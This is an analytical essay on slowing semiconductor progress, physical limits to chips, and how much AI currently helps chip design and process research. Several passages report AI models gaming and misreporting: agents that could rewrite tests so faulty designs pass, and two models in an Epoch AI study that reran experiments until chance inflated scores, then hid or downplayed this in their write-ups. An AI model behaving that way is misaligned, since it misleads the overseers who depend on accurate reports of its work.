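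Growth in chip performance per dollar shows no slowdown. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates that it grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that it doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips, or grew about 39 percent a year. The newer estimate covers only three years, and most of the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. But a nine-year comparison also gives 49 percent. NVIDIA's GB300 from 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar.

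### Why the measures have diverged

Until about 2005, engineers lowered a chip's voltage each time they shrank its transistors. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance, which shrinks with its size, and to the square of the voltage. Reducing every dimension and the voltage by 30 percent therefore cut the energy per switch by about two-thirds. Twice as many transistors could then switch 40 percent more often in the same area without producing more heat. If the voltage stays the same while the transistors shrink, the same increases in their number and speed double the heat.

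Voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. A transistor that runs at a lower voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in that threshold lets up to ten times as much current leak. According to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022), microprocessor performance rose about 1,000-fold in the 20 years before 2005, and faster switching supplied about half of the doublings. Since then, designers have had to get most of their gains by making chips do more operations at once.

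AI suits this approach because it consists largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. Designers can use extra transistors to add multipliers that share the same control circuits. Epoch AI estimates that the raw number of operations per second grew about 20 percent a year, and that specialised circuits and shorter number formats provided further gains. Rahman found that performance with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, grew 36 percent a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

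Shorter numbers save chip space because the size of a multiplier grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. Epoch AI's price-performance measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. Buyers whose software works with shorter numbers have therefore gained more than 49 percent a year.

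Manufacturers also combine several pieces of silicon in one package and stack memory beside or on top of the processor. This shortens the wires between them and puts more transistors into each product, but it does not make the transistors smaller or cheaper. Zhang warns that transistor counts can therefore give the illusion that Moore's law has continued, and prefers to measure transistor density.

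TSMC's figures for N2 and A14 imply that each new node cuts power use by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, so better manufacturing still makes chips about 15 percent more efficient per year. Measured in doublings, that is less than half of the 40 percent trend. The other sources of efficiency gains are harder to repeat. A company can switch from general-purpose to specialised circuits only once, and the length of 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more.

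### Research effort and returns since 2014

The research spending series that Bloom and colleagues compiled ends in 2014, and later figures are patchy. The most useful is Hutcheson's estimate of the rising cost of each node, which implies that research effort grows by 5 to 11 percent a year. The table uses 7 percent as the central case because research effort grew at that rate in earlier decades and it lies within Hutcheson's range.

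The growth rates in the table are continuous, like the 35 percent for Moore's law, so Epoch AI's 49 percent appears as 40 percent and its 40 percent as 34 percent. Dividing each rate by the growth rate of research effort gives r, and β is 1/r if λ is 1.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | r if effort grows 5% | r if effort grows 7% | r if effort grows 11% | β if effort grows 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
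| TSMC chip density, 2020–2028 | 7% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| Density doubling every three years | 23% | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| Operations per joule, AI chips | 34% | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| Price-performance, AI chips | 40% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.18 |

The second row uses Zhang's estimate from 2022, when the doubling time for density had already lengthened to more than three years.

Shulman and Davidson both expect r to have fallen somewhat, and Davidson and colleagues settle on around 4. For density, r fell from 5 to about 1, much more than either expects. The fall may be larger still, because dividing one growth rate by another is accurate only when growth is steady. If density grew 23 percent a year from 2014 to 2020 and 7 percent a year from 2020 to 2028, research productivity fell about fivefold between the midpoints of these periods while density rose only 2.7-fold. That gives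 a β of 1.7 and an r of 0.6.

For price-performance, r does not appear to have fallen. The central estimate of 5.7 is slightly above the 4.8 that Shulman's figures give for the period up to 2014. But 5.7 could easily be too high, because it compares progress in the best-selling kind of chip with research effort in the whole industry, and companies may have expanded research on AI chips much faster than other research. If effort on AI chips grew by 20 percent a year, r would be 2.

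The feedback loop depends on price-performance, so recent data do not contradict the claim that the loop could accelerate progress. But price-performance has grown partly because companies introduced specialised circuits, which they can do only once. If only the 20 percent annual growth in raw operations remained, with prices constant and effort growing at 7 percent, r would be about 2.6. If progress came to depend on density alone, r would be close to the threshold of 1 even with AI supplying every input.

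Delays between research and production make all these estimates less certain, because a burst of spending on AI chips today may not affect products for several years. TSMC's density figures describe only one company's manufacturing, while Bloom and colleagues used transistor counts for the industry's leading chips.

### Past predictions that Moore's law was ending

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times. In 1999, the industry's roadmap listed obstacles with "no known solutions", and the Intel researcher Paul Packan warned in the journal *Science* that the law was in serious danger. But transistor density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades.

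Industry forecasters in the early 2000s also wrongly expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues calculate that if NVIDIA's H100, with its 80 billion transistors, leaked as much per transistor as older flat designs, it would waste 520 watts, about as much as the whole chip is designed to use. Engineers avoided this with the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from three sides. 80 billion FinFETs would leak only about 0.01 watts.

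These forecasts failed because they assumed that engineers would keep the existing design. But other warnings were right. Lowering the voltage stopped making processors faster, and transistors stopped getting cheaper. In 2019, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang declared Moore's law finished and said growth had slowed to a few percent a year. He was early, since TSMC's next node still brought a large increase in density, but his description comes close to the 7 percent a year that TSMC's figures imply for 2020 to 2028.

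Kressel reports in *The end of Moore's Law?* that industry sources expect density to take ten years to double instead of two, which also matches those figures. Zhang proposes a milder slowdown, in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to x/ln(x), where x is the number of years since 1943. By that formula, growth in 2026 would be only about a sixth slower than in 1971, so it greatly understates the recent decline.

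The evidence for the current slowdown is also better than the evidence for the 1999 forecast was. The slowdown appears even in the gains TSMC itself announces, though the company has every reason to present its new nodes favourably.

### What limits smaller transistors

The pattern in which silicon atoms repeat is about half a nanometre wide, so no silicon transistor can have a gate shorter than that. Below some length, random heat motion starts to switch transistors on and off. Estimates that allow for this or for leakage put the minimum gate length at about 3 to 5 nanometres. Ho and colleagues assume that a whole transistor is about five times as wide as its gate and put the minimum width at 2.5 to 15 nanometres.

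The transistors on an H100 are on average about 100 nanometres apart. If manufacturers could place them 15 nanometres apart, 44 times as many would fit in the same area, and at 2.5 nanometres, 1,600 times as many. The industry plans much smaller reductions in spacing. The 2022 edition of an international industry roadmap projected that the distance between neighbouring gates would shrink from 48 nanometres at the 3-nanometre node to 38 by 2037. TrendForce reports that in the research centre imec's updated 2026 roadmap, this distance stays at about 42 nanometres for several nodes and reaches 39 by 2038.

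The dimensions of future nodes change little, although their names suggest otherwise. The imec roadmap runs from N2 in 2026 to A2, or "2 angstroms" (0.2 nanometres), around 2041 (alwaysbecurious, 2026, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*).

Most of the planned gains come from arranging transistors more tightly. Logic circuits need two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other can nearly double density without shrinking either. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, the research centre imec expects these stacked transistors to arrive with the A7 node, two nodes after A14. Samsung has already built them with gates 42 nanometres apart, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet*.

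Stacking makes heat a more serious limit. An H100 uses 700 watts over 814 square millimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre. Ten layers of the same circuits running at the same speed would produce ten times as much heat beneath the same surface. Memory that is idle most of the time is easier to stack, but extra processor layers are fully useful only if each operation takes less energy.

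### The minimum energy of computation

Physics sets a lower limit on that energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A real circuit needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much, because otherwise random thermal motion would often flip bits.

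Ho and colleagues use this principle to estimate a limit for CMOS, the kind of circuit in almost all current processors. They add up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The second term matters because wires use much of a modern chip's energy. Their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires or a lower voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor could still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then conduct only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the savings. Ho and colleagues therefore consider voltages from 0.1 to 0.6, and the choice of voltage within that range can alone change the energy used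 by wires 36-fold.

A simulation drew random values from a plausible range for each input and combined the results. Its central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100 at the same number format. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At 40 percent a year, chips would reach the limit about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022, or around 2038. The ends of the range give dates of around 2033 and 2043. If the trend has held since 2022, chips have already made about two of the 7.7 doublings.

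The limit also applies to price-performance, as Ho and colleagues point out, because electricity costs money even if chips become very cheap. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Under the extreme assumption that the chip were free, each operation would cost one-eleventh as much. If the chip were also 207 times as efficient, the cost would fall about 2,300-fold in total, which is 11 doublings of price-performance, or 19 years of progress at the current rate.

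### Technologies that could raise the limit

The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, which recover much of the energy stored in a transistor instead of turning it into heat. Landauer's limit therefore does not apply to them in the same way, but Ho and colleagues note that engineers would have to redesign their circuits substantially. The estimate also excludes circuits that compute inside memory, analog circuits, and wires made of carbon nanotubes.

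Optical switches can be faster than transistors. Constantin describes an experimental one from IBM as 1,000 times as fast as a conventional transistor. But the channels that carry light cannot be much narrower than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, so optical chips cannot be nearly as dense as electronic ones. Constantin's rough guess is that technologies other than transistors could improve computing speed by five to 1,000 times, or might never work.

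### What a ceiling means for adding researchers

The idea production function is a power law with no upper limit, so it cannot hold near a physical limit. The simplest correction is to use the equation until progress reaches a ceiling, then assume that progress stops there. The table applies this correction with β at 0.2, λ at 1 and initial growth of 35 percent a year, for ceilings that match the range given by Ho and colleagues.

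| Research effort | Time to reach 40-fold | Time to reach 200-fold | Time to reach 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 years | 27 years | 43 years |
| Growing 7% a year | 11 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Raised tenfold at once, then fixed | 1.6 years | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| AI replaces 60% of inputs | 5.5 years | 6.3 years | 6.7 years |

With a ceiling of 200, an industry that increases its staff tenfold ends up with the same chips as one that keeps its staff fixed, but gets them 24 years sooner. That is still a great benefit, but once chips reach the ceiling, researchers can't improve them further by refining the existing technology.

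In practice, progress would slow before it stopped. One way to model this is to multiply the growth rate by the share of the ceiling that remains:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S · (1 − A/K)

With K as the highest level the technology can reach, diminishing returns behave as if β were 0.2 + A/(K − A), which rises as A approaches K. When A is 1 percent of K, r is still 4.8. It falls to 3.2 at 10 percent and to 1 at 44 percent, where A has room for little more than one doubling.

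In this model, a high r in past data does little to rule out a nearby ceiling. The r of 5 up to 2014 fits a technology with no limit almost as well as one with six or seven doublings left. This weakens any forecast that applies the historical value to 10 or 20 more doublings, as Shulman's argument does when extended far into the future. It weakens forecasts of the first few doublings less, and during those an industry with many AI researchers could progress much faster than Moore's law.

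The recent r of about 1 for density could mean that conventional transistors are close to half of their practical ceiling. If so, their density could rise to only a little more than twice today's level, no matter how many researchers worked on it. But the fall in r could also reflect rising costs or a difficult change from one transistor design to the next, such as the change to the FinFET, which followed problems with current leakage.

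Researchers can raise K only by changing the technology, and a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one. In 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC made transistors on a full-size wafer from materials only a few atoms thick, which should leak less current than silicon at very small sizes. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the gates were 50 nanometres apart, slightly more than in today's silicon chips, and that 94 percent of the devices worked. At that rate, a chip with 80 billion transistors would have nearly 5 billion faulty ones.

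## What AI contributes to chip research today

Chip research includes designing chips for an existing manufacturing process, developing new processes, and finding new materials and devices. AI has progressed furthest in design, where engineers already do most of their work on computers.

Some AI tools save engineers' time, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. Others improve the chip itself or find something engineers did not know.

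### Arranging a chip's parts with AlphaChip

Designers must decide where on the chip to put large blocks such as memory. A poor arrangement makes the wires between them longer, which slows the chip and increases its energy use. In 2021, Google researchers described a system in *Nature* that learns this task by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The system, now called AlphaChip, places one block at a time and gets a score once it has placed them all. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

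Google has used AlphaChip widely. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive versions of Google's AI chips, and seven in a general-purpose processor. It also describes a blind comparison at Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 of 20 blocks and another on 15. The tools' licences prohibit publishing such comparisons, so outsiders cannot check the result.

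AlphaChip has done much worse in tests outside Google. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the original results. Goldie and colleagues had objected that an earlier version of this work tested a weakened system, with no pre-training on other chips and a twentieth as many processes gathering experience, on designs for old process nodes. They argue that pre-training matters because, on one processor design, a system without it took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.

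For the revision, Cheng and colleagues used Google's released pre-trained model, ran about ten times as many of those processes as before, trained the model for twice as long as Google suggests, and added 7-nanometre designs. They compared it with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that help, and sometimes accepts one that makes the layout worse to avoid getting stuck. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven of nine tests, while AlphaChip came closer to the required timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests on large designs.

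The table shows their results for a four-core processor on a 12-nanometre process. Wire length and power are relative to AlphaChip's layout. Total lateness adds up how far signals miss their deadlines, in clock periods, so lower is better. For computing, one graphics processor (GPU) counts as ten ordinary processors.

| Layout method | Wire length | Power | Total lateness | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
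| AlphaChip, with practice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43 | 17,000 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.87 | 0.98 | 46 | 710 processor-hours |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 0.66 | 0.95 | 139 | 2 processor-hours |
| Human experts | 0.71 | 0.95 | 15 | Under 12 hours of work |

Goldie and colleagues think it is unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, which might have borrowed from it. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019 version of Cadence's software on one design, it did about as well as the newer version.

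They also found that AlphaChip's score, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion, can improve without the chip getting better. Among 30 good layouts of one design, better scores were associated with somewhat shorter wires but hardly at all with better timing.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production, but not that they are better than those from other methods. The older methods did better in public tests. Google's designers use the system on blocks much like those it was trained on, which may explain part of the difference between Google's experience and the public results. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Goldie and colleagues built AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop one of the rival methods.

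*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as needing too many attempts to learn. To address this, it proposes learning what makes a good layout from experts' work.

Even a much better layout tool would bring a limited gain. Cheng and colleagues tested six layouts of another 12-nanometre design, and the worst used 17 percent more power than the best. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been growing by about 40 percent a year, so that difference equals less than six months of progress.

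### AI agents that write and check designs

Language models can help at an earlier stage, when engineers describe a chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what a circuit does in each clock cycle. Other software then converts this code into a network of transistors and wires.

Several companies now sell AI agents for this work. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software, has announced a platform called Autopilot with seven specialised agents. It should become generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A Synopsys executive told SiliconANGLE that the company's agents take over repetitive tasks and shorten the time to tape-out, when designers send a finished design to the fab, but the article gives no figures (*Chip design complexity drives Synopsys*, 2026).

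Cognichip, a smaller company, launched its own system in September 2026. The company says the system can turn a specification into RTL, find and fix errors, and improve the design's speed, power use and size. It claims this cuts work from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). Cognichip trained its models on more than ten million samples that it designed itself or generated with software, presumably because chip companies keep their designs secret.

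These claims all come from vendors, who choose which task to time and what to compare it with. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, notes that Synopsys reported a speedup of up to 50-fold, but only for a selected workflow that ends with checked RTL. If that workflow took up a third of a three-year project, making it 50 times as fast would shorten the project from 36 months to about 24, an overall speedup of only about 1.5-fold.

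AI's ability to find mistakes may matter more than its ability to write code quickly. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured chips, and 75 percent ran late. These figures are self-reported, and a design-software vendor sponsored the survey, but they suggest that errors are common. Fixing an error after manufacturing usually requires making the chip again, which takes about four months at an advanced node. AI that caught more errors beforehand would save fab time as well as engineers' time.

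Letting the same AI write a design and its tests is risky. If an engineer asks for a change that "preserves throughput", they could mean the average data rate or the rate in every cycle. An AI that misreads the request can write a faulty circuit and a test that wrongly passes it. Using several AI models may not help if they share training data and make the same mistake. An agent could also change a test until a faulty design passes. Wang recommends giving someone else control over the requirements and tests so the agent cannot relax them.

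AI agents can also produce designs faster than engineers and simulation computers can check them, so progress can slow even as the number of designs rises. A similar problem affects software. Wang cites a randomised study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, though current tools are much better.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, the most prominent chip that a company says it designed with AI's help. It is OpenAI's first chip and is designed specifically to run language models. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to develop, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". The Rapidus executive Ishimaru says a specialised chip usually takes about three years from concept to shipment.

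The two figures may not cover the same work. OpenAI describes the nine months both as the time to tape-out and as the time "from design to production", but making the first wafers takes several months after tape-out. OpenAI has not said how long the project would have taken without AI, and Broadcom had already designed many specialised chips. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, complains that the companies disclosed few details.

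OpenAI reports that in early tests the Jalapeño chip did substantially more work per watt than the best existing chips. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* also reported gains in efficiency and throughput over NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But a specialised chip should beat a more general one at the task it was designed for, as Google's AI chips did long before language models could help design them. Jalapeño's performance is therefore little evidence that AI makes chips better, though the chip is some evidence that AI saves design time.

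Shortening design time has a lasting but limited benefit. If AI cut development from three years to one, each new chip could use manufacturing processes and design ideas two years newer. With price-performance growing 49 percent a year, chips would offer about 2.2 times as much performance for their price. After that, they would improve at the old rate, unless designers also learned more by building new generations more often.

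### The Lam Research contest between engineers and algorithms

Process development is harder to automate because each test uses a wafer. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, measured how much AI could help by setting up a contest between the company's engineers and three algorithms (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023).

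The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide using plasma, an electrically charged gas. Each player chose a recipe of settings, such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. A simulator then showed what the hole would look like. Lam had calibrated the simulator with real data. It used no wafers in the contest because they would have been expensive and too variable for a fair comparison.

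Players tried to meet the target at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 for a wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for use of the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target.

Three of the engineers had more than seven years of experience, and three had less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best of them met the target for $105,000.

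The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with no information about etching. Each of the three algorithms made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 cost less than the expert's. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

Engineers made rapid progress at first because they knew roughly what each setting does. They struggled near the end because a change that corrected one measurement often spoiled another. Kanarik and colleagues therefore had the expert start and an algorithm finish, giving the algorithm the expert's results and a narrower range of settings to search.

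With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the typical cost fell to $52,000, about half the $105,000 the expert had needed alone. If the expert handed over too early, even the better algorithms beat the expert's cost in fewer than half of their attempts. Handing over too late also raised the cost, because by then the algorithm chose better experiments than the expert did.

The costs cover wafers, measurements and machine time, but not salaries. The gain therefore comes from needing fewer experiments, and additional researchers cannot easily substitute for experiments. In the earlier weak-link example, where 40 percent of research inputs stay fixed and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI could make research at most 2.5 times as fast. If each advance also needed only half as many experiments, this limit would double to 5 times.

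Algorithms would probably help less in real process development than in the contest, which covered only one step. A chip needs hundreds of steps, and changing one can cause problems in another. The algorithms also tested one recipe per batch, while the engineers averaged four. An algorithm could therefore save money but need as many rounds of testing as an engineer, so the project would not finish any sooner.

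On the other hand, a language model trained on the published research might do well in the early stage too, because it would start with some knowledge of plasma, which these algorithms lacked. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with such knowledge could take over sooner. They also expected engineers to resist recipes that nobody could explain, since the algorithms changed many settings at once, while people usually changed one or two.

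### Process development since the contest

Lam said in a 2023 press release, reposted as *AI for IC process technology development*, that it was applying the study's lessons to its own development work. The release gave no figures for the effect on real processes.

Much of the later research has tried to predict results without a wafer. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper, presents a neural network that predicts the shape an etching recipe will produce. It cites an earlier network whose predictions of one kind of etching error were off by less than 15 percent on average. Such predictions can rule out bad recipes, but the final settings have to be accurate almost to the atom. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to keep needing new measurements near the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways.

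AI can also replace slow physics simulations. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a 2026 review, lists neural networks that shorten circuit simulations and systems that automatically generate training data from conventional simulators. Both save computing time and engineers' time. But a network trained on a simulator's output will usually repeat the simulator's errors, so engineers cannot use it to find where the simulator's physics is wrong.

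### New materials and devices

AI systems such as Google DeepMind's GNoME can predict which materials are stable, but stability is weak evidence that a material would make a good transistor. Someone still has to make the material and test it.

Some uses of AI in chip research are still only proposals. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a 2026 review, outlines a system that would choose a photoresist's chemistry and the process settings together. AI would also monitor the production line for gradual changes and recommend corrections. This could reduce the trial and error needed to introduce a new photoresist, but the proposal is not evidence that it does.

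AI has been more successful at finding new shapes for devices made of familiar materials. In August 2026, Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported that scientists had used an algorithm to shrink three components of optical chips by up to 500 times. The components, which handle tasks such as separating light by wavelength, are a few micrometres long. Engineers have applied similar methods to radio-frequency circuits, where the shape of the metal also determines how waves travel through it.

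The optical result is new knowledge, because the scientists describe the designs as beyond human intuition. A 500-fold reduction is almost nine doublings, but it applies to three components and frees space only on optical chips. It could help move data between processors but does not fit more transistors on them.

The task also suits AI unusually well because a computer can use the known equations for light to calculate what a proposed shape will do before anyone builds it. It is much harder to predict how a new material will behave after hundreds of manufacturing steps.

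### How well AI does open-ended research

Tuning a recipe and shrinking a component both have a clear target, but much of research involves deciding what to try and whether a result means anything. Researchers have tested AI's ability to make these judgments mainly in AI research, where experiments need only computers. The results probably overstate how well AI would do in process development, which also requires physical work and unpublished knowledge.

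*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper about the human method.

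Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. With equal training time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol also appeared to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the score. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Someone would have to check all the work of an AI that does this, so it would save less time.

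Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about the human method during training, but neither matched it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

Another group of researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. The group's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most earlier tests had used narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

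Together, these studies cover three research questions, and newer models may already do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research requires are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

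### Which chip research is as easy to check as mathematics

AI's record in 2026 is far stronger in mathematics than in chip research. AI systems solved many open mathematical problems that year. A computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, so an AI can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail.

AI also does well when a computer can measure success directly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a 2026 forum post, describes an AI system whose GPU program ran over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. Expert programmers said the system used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better. A gain like this makes existing chips more useful.

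Some chip research allows such checks, but most of it needs estimates or physical tests.

| Work | How engineers can check a result | What the check leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a circuit to do the same thing | A program proves that the two versions are equivalent | Speed and power use |
| Designing a new circuit | Simulation, or a proof that it meets stated requirements | Whether the requirements are right and complete |
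| Laying out a chip | Software estimates timing and power | Whether the manufactured chip matches the estimates |
| Tuning a process step | Test wafers and microscope images | Effects on other steps and on yield |
| Developing a new transistor or material | Building and measuring samples | Whether billions will work reliably in a product |

The work in the first row is closest to mathematics. A simulation is weaker than a proof because it covers only the cases that someone runs. Even a proof can show only that a circuit meets its requirements, not that the requirements describe what users need.

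AI should therefore keep improving fastest in circuit design. A company could let thousands of agents search for smaller or faster versions of a circuit, discard every version that fails the equivalence proof, and run slower checks on the best few. In process development, the same agents would have to share a limited number of wafers.

The exaggeration that Owen and Bye observed is also more expensive to detect in physical experiments. Two wafers processed with the same recipe can come out slightly differently, so an agent that repeats a test often enough will eventually get a good result by luck. Engineers would have to use more wafers to check whether the improvement is real.

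### Whether AI has changed the pace of chip progress

AI has not yet visibly sped up chip progress. TSMC's new nodes bring only small gains in density. Price-performance grew no faster from 2023 to 2025 than over the whole period from 2016 to 2025, although Google introduced several generations of chips with AlphaChip layouts during that time.

AI could be having a modest effect that is too small to detect. If AI tools have raised effective research effort by 10 percent and λ is 1, growth in price-performance would at first rise from 49 percent a year to 55 percent. Epoch AI's estimate is too uncertain to show a difference that small. AI may also have offset part of what would have been a worse slowdown.

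The newest tools, Cognichip's system and Synopsys's Autopilot, appeared in the second half of 2026, so they have also had little time to make a difference. If a specialised chip takes about three years from concept to shipment, many of the first chips that companies design with these tools from the start will reach customers around 2029, or sooner if the tools work as well as the vendors claim. Any effect on density will probably take longer, because TSMC has already set out its plans for 2028 and a new process needs years of tests on real wafers.
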